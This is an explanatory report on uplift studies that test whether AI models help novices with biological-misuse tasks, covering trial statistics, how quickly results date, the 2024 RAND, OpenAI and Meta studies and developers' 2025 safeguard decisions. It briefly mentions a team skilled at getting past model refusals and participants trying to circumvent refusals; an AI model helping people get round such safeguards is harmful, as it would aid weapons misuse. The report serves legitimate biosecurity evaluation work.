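# How quickly studies of AI assistance for biological misuse go out of date

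## What does an uplift study measure, and how should its result be read?

An uplift study is an experiment that tests whether people do better at a task with an AI model than without one. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In biology, the tasks are ones that someone intending misuse would need to complete, such as finding the right literature, planning an experiment or growing cells in a laboratory. Students and researchers also do these tasks routinely for legitimate reasons. Uplift studies are needed because a model's high scores on biology questions don't show whether someone without training could act on its answers.

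Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what similar people achieve without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the same comparison in their definition in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, which reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running them. Others use the word more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists definitions that contradict one another. Some cover any gain in human performance, some cover only help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for a change from one model version to the next, with no people involved. The guidelines also object that "uplift" presupposes an improvement, when access to a model may change nothing or make people perform worse. That objection is fair, and the simplest answer is to let uplift be zero or negative.

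Uplift is a comparison between groups of people, so it is not a property of the model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several leading models and found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which means the novices often failed to draw on ability the models had. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes trials of this kind as measuring both a model's maximum capability and people's ability to use it. To separate the two, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want every study to have three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model.

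### A trial from start to finish

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 200 novices, people with little or no laboratory training. They cannot recruit would-be attackers, so they use students or other paid volunteers, whose motives and persistence may be quite different. A computer then assigns each volunteer at random to one of two groups of 100. If the volunteers chose for themselves, the keener or more technically minded might choose the group with the model, and the researchers could not separate the model's effect from the effect of those traits. Random assignment spreads such traits roughly evenly across both groups.

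An uplift study gives one group the model and the internet, and gives the control arm only ordinary internet search. Keeping AI from a control arm is harder than keeping a drug from patients in a medical trial, because anyone can open a chatbot. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 control participants still reported using them occasionally.

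Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers fix in advance what counts as success. A measurement, such as a set number of living cells by the last day, works better than an observer's impression. Graders should not know which group each sample came from. Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, and what they expect of AI may affect how they work.

The researchers count successes among everyone they assigned, including people who gave up or barely used the model. This measures the effect of *offering* a model. A good report also gives the effect among people who used it.

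### Two ways to state the result

Suppose 10 of the 100 people in the control arm succeed, and 15 of the 100 with the model. There are two common summaries:

- Risk ratio: 15% ÷ 10% = 1.5. People with the model succeeded one and a half times as often.
- Difference: 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points. For every 20 people who got the model, one more succeeded.

Neither the risk ratio nor the absolute difference in success rates is enough alone. A rise from 1% to 1.5% and a rise from 60% to 90% both give a risk ratio of 1.5, but the first adds one success in 200 people and the second adds 60. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and can be compared across tasks. If nobody in the control arm succeeds but someone using the model does, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a sign that the model has made an impossible task possible. That sign is unreliable in a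 small study. If the true success rate without the model is 10% and the control arm has only five people, there is a 59% chance that none of them succeeds.

### Chance, and what a null result can hide

The margin of fifteen successes to ten is small, and a second trial with 200 different volunteers might reverse it. A confidence interval gives a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. For the invented trial, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.2 for the risk ratio, and from about −4 to +14 percentage points for the difference. The model may have slightly lowered the success rate, left it unchanged, or tripled it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that, over many valid uses of the method, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. The 95% is not the probability that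 this particular interval contains it.

Since the interval includes "no difference" (a ratio of 1, or 0 points), the trial has a null result, meaning it shows no statistically significant difference. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the model does not help. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers contain this mistake about their own non-significant findings.

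A study with low statistical power can easily miss a real effect. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10% to 15%. A trial with 100 people per group would have only about 19% power, so roughly four out of five such trials would return a null result even though the model increases success by half. Reaching the customary 80% would take nearly 700 people per group, and even then, as *Replication of null results* points out, one trial in five would miss the effect. Researchers also have to guess the success rates when they choose the number of participants. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that far more novices would finish than did. At the rate they saw in the control arm, their power to detect a doubling of the odds of success was about 36%.

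To support the claim that a model makes no *meaningful* difference, researchers must choose the smallest effect that would matter before the study, then test whether the data exclude effects that large. In practice, this equivalence test checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the chosen limits. If the limits are 10 percentage points in either direction, the invented trial fails the test because its 90% interval reaches almost 13. With 1,000 people per group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 7 points, and the researchers could conclude that the model helps, but by less than the amount they had decided would matter.

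Interpreting an uplift study depends on the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, which statistics cannot determine. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase in the success rate as an example, with 95% power to detect it. If the rate rose from 10% to 50%, about 30 people per group would be enough. A trial of that size would almost always miss a rise from 10% to 15%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people might try and how much damage one success could do.

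### Other kinds of evidence

Wet-lab trials, in which participants do physical laboratory work, come closest to the real question. Only they test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a problem that no written test would have caught. While they were designing their pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio frequently produced instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. But wet-lab trials are slow, use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and follow only one route out of many. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

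In silico trials still compare two groups of people, but participants answer questions or write plans on a computer or paper instead of doing lab work. This format let Zhang and colleagues give their novices eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Such a trial can show whether untrained people get correct, usable information from a model, but not whether they could carry out the plan in a lab. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) report that many of the people they consulted who had run uplift studies considered in silico tasks a highly dubious proxy for a realistic threat.

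Benchmarks have no human participants. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists easy repetition as part of a benchmark's purpose. Researchers often compare the model's score with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same tasks. Benchmarks are the best way to see whether one model knows more than another, but they do not measure what a person would achieve with either. A low score used to be reassuring, because a model that did worse than specialists probably could not turn a novice into one. METR notes that models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks. Those high scores remove the reassurance, but they do not prove that a model can turn a novice into a specialist.

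Expert judgment covers questions that nobody can ethically test, such as how a real group with money and bad intentions would behave over a year. Specialists may estimate a risk directly, or they may red-team a model, which means probing it for dangerous answers and assessing what it produces. They disagree a great deal about how much risk AI adds in biology, and their collective judgment can be badly wrong. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 27% of the novices with models would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Expert judgment is still indispensable, if only to decide how far a result from paid students working with harmless cells applies in other settings.

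Developers need such decisions because of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. Many developers have published frameworks containing such commitments, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes. The wording rarely translates into a number. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices and Anthropic on models that "significantly help" people to deploy weapons. It is unclear whether a risk ratio of 1.5 would count as meaningful, or a difference of 5 percentage points as significant help. Many thresholds also leave unclear whether the people in the comparison already have some kind of AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers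 to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, and to disclose whether they decided this before seeing the data.

### Six things on which every result depends

A result from an uplift study holds for one model, one way of using it, one group of participants, one task, one comparison group and one date. The result may be different if any of these changes.

An uplift study's result depends on the model tested, which can be hard to pin down even within a single study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that "the same exact model" had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The result also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and user skill that draw out what a model can do. Elicitation can improve while the model stays the same, and participants differ in their skill.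 Another interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

The choice of task matters because a task that is too easy or too hard can hide uplift. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five volunteers without the model completed the work within two attempts, against four of the five with it. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a task which most of the control arm can manage will hide uplift even where it exists. A task that nobody can complete, with or without the model, hides it just as much. The result also depends on what the comparison group uses. The same model will look more useful compared with plain internet search than with last year's chatbot. The date of the trial matters separately from the model, since the public's habits with AI and the tools in ordinary use keep changing.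 Even if the same volunteers repeated the trial with the same model half a year later, they would bring different habits and tools to it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template that requires the writer to state most of these conditions. Any claim wider than the completed sentence needs more evidence. For the invented trial, the sentence might read, "Among 200 adults without laboratory training, access to model A for eight weeks in early 2026, after a short course in using it, changed the share who completed the task by an estimated 5 percentage points (95% interval −4 to +14), compared with internet search alone."

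Suppose the researchers repeat the trial with model B, a newer release, and keep the other conditions as similar as they can. The control arm again succeeds 10% of the time, while 30 of the 100 people using model B succeed. The risk ratio is 3, the difference is 20 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.6 to 5.8, which excludes 1. The result has changed from null to large and statistically significant, even though the first trial contained no error. But the new model's contribution to that change is less certain than it looks. Model A's interval reached 3.2, so the first trial did not exclude a threefold increase, and the two ratios, each based on a separate small control arm, are close enough that chance could explain the difference between them.

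## How soon are the models in a study overtaken?

The researchers in the invented example could repeat their trial as soon as model B came out. Real uplift studies take so long that newer models have usually replaced the tested ones before the results appear. Most of the public evidence comes from five studies with human participants, published between January 2024 and February 2026. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small teams at RAND, a US research institute, to plan hypothetical attacks on paper. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which biology experts and students answered written questions. The other three are the Los Alamos pilot, the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran at the non-profit Active Site, and the computer-based study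 by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

| Study | Models tested (release date) | Data collection | Publication | Among the leading models at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | Two unnamed models, as of summer 2023 | Dates not given; seven weeks per team | 25 January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (version of 13 June 2023) and a research-only GPT-4 | Dates not given | 31 January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) |
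| Romero-Severson and colleagues (Los Alamos) | o1 (5 December 2024) | Dates not given; probably between February and July 2025 | 15 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) |
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | At the start: o3 (16 April 2025), Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025), the Gemini 2.5 series (from March 2025) and others. Added later: Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August 2025), GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (both 5 February 2026), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) |
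| Zhang and colleagues (Scale AI and SecureBio) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025), o3 and o4-mini (16 April 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview of 6 May 2025), Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) and others | Dates not given; Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through | 26 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (both 5 February 2026) |

The Los Alamos dates are inferred from two facts. Participants were encouraged to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described findings on 2 July. By then the study had already changed models once. When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced the study in July 2024, it planned to test GPT-4o, then the latest version of ChatGPT. The paper came out 17 months after that announcement and eight months after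 OpenAI released o3, the successor to the model it tested.

Studies done on paper or on a computer also appeared months after the models they tested. OpenAI published its study 232 days after the date of the GPT-4 version it used, although no participant worked for more than five hours. Zhang and colleagues published 280 days after the release of Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues, whose study required a laboratory and eight weeks of attendance, published 272 days after the same release.

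### The Active Site trial, session by session

When the first session began on 26 June 2025, Claude Opus 4 was five weeks old. Hong and colleagues had decided to give the model arm new releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as they arrived. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August, the day it came out, and had it for the last 12 of the 39 sessions. They got Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August and had it for the last five. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes for METR that four new frontier models launched during it. The trial blocked models from other companies, which may explain why the paper names only two.

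Adding models during the trial kept it closer to what the public could use, but made it less clear what the trial was testing. Anyone who finished a task in July did so without GPT-5. The tasks also opened at different times. GPT-5 was available for 12 of the 17 sessions of the last task, RNA quantification, which opened in session 23, but for a much smaller share of the time on earlier tasks. The overall result therefore reflects whatever three companies offered over one summer, and it can't be used to estimate the effect of GPT-5 alone. Zhang and colleagues also added a model, Claude Opus 4, during their study, although only 11% of their participants used it. If either team had fixed its list of models on the first day, its result would have been easier to interpret but would have applied to models that were already being replaced.

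Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is dated 18 February 2026, 237 days after the study's first session and 180 days after its last, on 22 August 2025. In those 180 days, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The paper presents its result as a snapshot of mid-2025, which is the right way to cite it.

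### Where the time goes

The laboratory sessions lasted eight weeks, but Righetti estimates that the whole effort took a dedicated team of four more than a year. They had to design tasks, test them, and get approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee. They then had to recruit volunteers who had almost no laboratory experience and could attend four-hour sessions five days a week for all eight weeks. They advertised at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events, aiming for 160 people and enrolling 153. Every volunteer needed safety training and a four-hour course in using language models before the first session.

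More staff would not have shortened the sessions much, since cells need time to grow and novices need several attempts. The team had run a pilot, but on the second day so few people were passing the warm-up task that the researchers added an easier standard for moving on.

Blinding adds further steps. Two coordinators who had no part in the analysis collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them. The statisticians registered their plan and wrote their code before they learned who had been in which group. Someone also has to read hundreds of pages of conversations with the models to find where the advice was wrong. Finally, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security authorised publication after considering whether it could do harm.

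The written studies also had delays. OpenAI's participants had to pass criminal background checks and take confidentiality training, and the experts worked in a secure facility with their phones confiscated. At RAND, each team had seven weeks to write its plan. Eight specialists then scored every plan, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and scored the plans again.

Some of this work doesn't have to be repeated. Righetti expects later trials to be faster now that the methods exist, and thinks a lack of skilled people is a bigger constraint than a lack of money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives as the cost of LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. Once the volunteers are in place, it is straightforward to give some of them another model.

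### What a developer can wait for

According to Righetti, an AI company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. The laboratory sessions alone would take longer than that, even if the tasks were already approved, the volunteers were ready and the analysis was done overnight. A company could start earlier with an unfinished model, but the result would be for a version the public never gets. After a pilot with only ten people, Romero-Severson and colleagues likewise expected such studies to take weeks to months, which is too long to run one for every release. They also didn't think one study could serve as a lasting baseline, because even a change to the user interface might increase or reduce uplift.

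A result that arrives after release is still useful if the developer can act on it. Righetti argues that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He accepts that this fails for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. The argument also depends on an estimate of how many people would attempt misuse in those months, which uplift trials do not measure. He proposes running trials on a regular schedule, separately from releases, and relying on benchmarks in between.

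### Three ways a result can age

A finding may still hold after the model in the study has been replaced. During their trial of GPT-4, OpenAI's researchers noticed that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than they had expected. Replacing GPT-4 doesn't affect that observation, because it was about the internet.

Newer models may also reverse a finding. In the clearest case, low benchmark scores were reassuring until models beat the specialists. People noticed quickly because anyone with access can run the same questions on a new model.

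There is no equally clear reversal among the human studies, though two RAND publications can look like one. In January 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) announced the study in which Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that current models do raise the risk. But they argued from case studies, including one of a Norwegian extremist who taught himself to make explosives, and did not repeat the earlier exercise, so we don't know how the 2023 teams would have done with 2025 models. Mouton and colleagues had also limited their conclusion to existing models and noted that they had not measured how far short those models fell, so nobody could tell how many model generations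 the conclusion would last.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of any of the five studies with newer models, so it is usually unknown whether their findings still hold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September 2026, still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed, though the models in all five studies were more than a year old by then. It would be a mistake to assume either that an old null result still applies or that better models must have overturned it.

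### Rules on when to retest

Developers' early rules mostly tied retesting to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for them at every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for them at a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. These thresholds differ widely, and none of the companies based its number on evidence about how quickly uplift grows.

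More recent rules are tied more to model releases and the calendar. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to assess every frontier model before deploying it externally. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess a model before release and update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip the update if the model has not changed, but this exemption is weak for uplift because elicitation can improve even when the model stays the same.

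Anthropic released four successive versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and February 2026, 73 to 111 days apart, and the industry has not slowed down since. A company that waited for the six-month deadline would usually have replaced its model at least once by then, so the duty to assess each new model before release matters more than the deadline.

But a developer can satisfy that duty without a new human trial. Under the Code of Practice, developers may use several methods, including uplift studies, benchmarks and red-teaming. OpenAI's framework separates automated tests, which the company can run on every model, from slower "deep dives" such as wet-lab studies. Developers can meet the rules at the pace of new releases only because the faster tests are allowed. A trial that took as long as Active Site's, which had 237 days between the first session and the paper, would miss a six-month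 deadline by nearly two months unless the researchers shared their results with the developer before publication.

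## What did the studies of 2024 find?

The trials published in 2024 tested models that developers have since replaced. RAND and OpenAI released theirs in January, and Meta reported a test of its Llama 3 models in July. All three organisations compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and none reported a statistically significant difference. They judged participants' written work, and none required laboratory work.

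### Planning an attack on paper

Mouton and colleagues recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and formed 15 teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of these teams, three for each of four fictional scenarios. The attackers in the scenarios were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called "LLM A", and one had the internet and "LLM B". RAND withheld the models' names so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over the seven weeks.

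Eight specialists scored the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology would work, and the other four, who were security specialists, judged whether the operation would. Because an attack fails if either half fails, RAND penalised lopsided plans by multiplying the two marks and taking the square root. A plan with 3 for biology and 3 for operations gets 3.0, while a plan with 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

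The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, the teams with LLM A 3.64, and the teams with LLM B 2.96. Overall, the teams with a model averaged 0.22 points lower than those without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur 64% of the time. No team came near a score of 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins.

RAND gave models to three extra teams working on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The other team, which was practised at getting past models' refusals, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. But Mouton and colleagues attributed that score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. Only four specialists had marked the plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans'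 scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. That is plausible, and it means differences between teams could easily have hidden any effect of the models.

Meta's exercise was similar but much shorter. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to write a fictional plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some scientific or operational experience. Llama 3 could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Specialists scored each plan at four stages. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for either type of attack. It judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

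Outsiders cannot check that judgment, because Meta did not publish the number of teams, their scores or a confidence interval. Meta reported that a power analysis showed the sample was large enough, but did not say what size of effect it could detect. For its trial on cyberattacks, Meta did give the number of volunteers, 62. The missing figures matter more because Meta published Llama 3's weights and could not take them back if the test had missed something.

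### Answering questions with GPT-4

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 experts with PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each question concerned a different agent, so that no participant would learn a complete process.

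Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. It scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, meaning whether it included the key steps, and for completeness, meaning whether it included the details needed to carry them out. Among the experts, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 and completeness 0.82 points higher. The students gained 0.25 and 0.41. People using GPT-4 were not noticeably faster, their answers were not noticeably more original, and they did not find the questions easier. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect longer answers, since a chatbot writes everything out while someone searching the web may not note down every detail they find.

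The study cannot show that GPT-4 helped experts more than students, because the experts had the research-only version, which answered risky questions directly, and the students had the public version. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, a level it treated as grounds for greater concern. On almost every question, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. On one question, 4 of the 25 experts with the model reached it, compared with 1 of the 25 without. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called this fourfold difference eye-opening. The difference deserved a follow-up, but the numbers are tiny. If five experts were going to succeed with or without the model, at least four of them would land in the GPT-4 group by chance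 about one time in six.

### The correction for multiple comparisons

None of these differences met OpenAI's standard for statistical significance, but that standard was stricter than usual. Researchers normally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test. OpenAI made 50 comparisons (five measures, five questions and two kinds of participant). If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one "significant" result at that threshold.

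OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction to guard against false positives from running many tests. The correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for 50 tests the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001. A difference with a p-value of 0.01 would be significant in a single test but not after the correction. The correction did not change the experts' estimated gain of 0.88 points, only whether OpenAI could call it statistically significant.

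In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure. Marcus argued that it should have done so. He wrote that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who search many measures for a chance result, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate.

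Marcus was right that the correction made it too easy to overlook the main result. But OpenAI had listed five measures without making one primary, and a result on total accuracy is weaker evidence if that measure is chosen after seeing the data. Marcus wanted a larger study of experts with a single test registered in advance. He also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five questions, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison overstates the evidence because the same people answered all five questions. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few abler experts, it would tend to lead on several questions at once.

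OpenAI's researchers were not reassured by the lack of statistical significance. They noted that standard tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while missing a real danger may be the more serious mistake, and they thought the research-only GPT-4 might well help experts find information. They were less careful in their summary, where they wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". The gain they measured was an estimate, so the true gain could have been larger.

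### Why real help could have gone unnoticed

The trials were too small to rule out moderate effects. The team scores that RAND published give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, so the models could have improved the plans by about 0.8 points. Mouton and colleagues estimated that the smallest change they could detect was roughly 1 point, and even a true effect of that size would have reached statistical significance in only about half of such trials.

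OpenAI likewise said that its study could detect only very large effects. With 25 people per group, a test of the kind it used has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary). With the significance threshold lowered to 0.001, the difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, well above the 0.8 that researchers conventionally call large.

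Refusals also held some participants back. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, and one team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more freely, but it was slow and its answers needed checking. RAND did not test models without safeguards, so its result partly reflects the models' refusals, not only their knowledge. In OpenAI's trial, an automated search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', though these figures include a few technical errors that looked like refusals. The students spent some of their limited time trying to get round the refusals. Hong and colleagues later reduced this problem by using models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block risky requests.

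Scoring also removed some information. In OpenAI's study, people who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who got everything else right could therefore score much like someone who got nothing right. He also suggested that RAND could have learned more by comparing why the plans would fail, since two plans with the same low score may have quite different flaws.

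It was also unclear how large a gain would have been alarming. OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the lack of well-defined criteria for uplift among the limitations shared by both January studies.

The most basic limit was that both studies tested written answers instead of laboratory work. This could overstate a model's risk, because a better plan does not necessarily mean more danger, or understate it, because a written test misses any help the model might give when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI's researchers suspected that laboratory access and expertise were bigger obstacles than information, since so much dangerous information was already online. If they were right, both studies tested for uplift where the internet already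 served people fairly well and a model had the least to add.

### From test results to claims about language models

RAND compared plans written with and without LLM A and LLM B, OpenAI reported scores for GPT-4, and Meta assessed Llama 3. Their conclusions concerned only the models tested. Other statements that year covered language models in general and usually left out the distinction between planning an attack and carrying one out.

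Some of this began in the RAND report itself. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but they also concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models available in summer 2023. A null result from twelve teams cannot establish that. The chat logs were better evidence, because they found no answer in them that gave a team critical information it could not have got online. They also admitted that they could have got a null result even if the models were dangerous, because of the participants' lack of expertise or the design of the exercise.

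RAND went further in its newsletter, where it wrote that the results suggested "today's LLMs do not increase the operational risk of a biological attack". This applied a finding about two unnamed models to every model then available, and treated a finding about plans as a finding about attacks. The version that Walsh quoted, from RAND's announcement of the study, omitted the word "today's". He thought both RAND and OpenAI had overstated their results, because neither had tested whether anyone could create a weapon. In 2025, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's contrary judgment about newer models.

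The press again shortened the findings. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) summarized OpenAI's study on the news site Semafor a day after the study appeared. The headline was about making a weapon, but OpenAI had graded answers to written questions.

Researchers also overstated the risk. In 2023, Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students without scientific training to use chatbots to plan an attack, and concluded that such models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible". They had no comparison group using only the internet, so they could not tell what the chatbots had added.

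By the end of the year, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical review of four studies of language models: the Soice exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a test of Claude 3 by Anthropic. They argued that no study comparing a model with the internet had shown a significant increase in what people could do. They also argued that even if a model did make information easier to find, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that nobody had tested whether better information led to success at those later stages. They noted that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of the four studies, which makes the studies' agreement less independent than it looks.

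Peppin and colleagues made a good case that the evidence for an increased risk was weak. Their conclusion that publicly available models did not meaningfully increase the risk was less well supported, because the trials they relied on could have missed a moderate effect. They also wrote that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, although their own table lists Anthropic's result as "minor uplift" of unclear significance. They supported a general claim about language models by citing the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which had concluded in January 2024 that such models did not "at this time" significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon.

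They did not extend their conclusion to future models. They described biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible. They also cited OpenAI's finding that its newer o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still rated the risk from the early o1 versions as limited, because people without expertise would lack the hands-on laboratory skills.

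## Why did AI developers change their judgment in 2025?

At the end of 2024, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI thought its models were good enough at biology to need the stronger safeguards its policy reserved for dangerous models. By the end of July 2025, each had released a model with those safeguards. They acted because they could no longer confidently rule out that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon, although neither company had shown that its model could.

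### Six months of announcements

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT mode that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, which describes the model's abilities and risks, rated its biological risk as "Medium" because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The next level, "High", was for models that could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of that level, and that it expected them to reach it "in the near future". Specialists who had tried deep research thought that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by it.

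Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month. Under the company's policy, all its earlier models had needed only the second level of safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the system card, Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet "sufficiently far away" from that threshold, but saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. A month later, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported "early warning" signs of rapid progress. The company still thought its models could not "reliably guide a novice malicious actor" through the key practical steps.

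Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards. These included separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* said that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these safeguards. Its longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explained that Opus 4 had done so much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on key tests that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was similarly tentative about a serious biological threat in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

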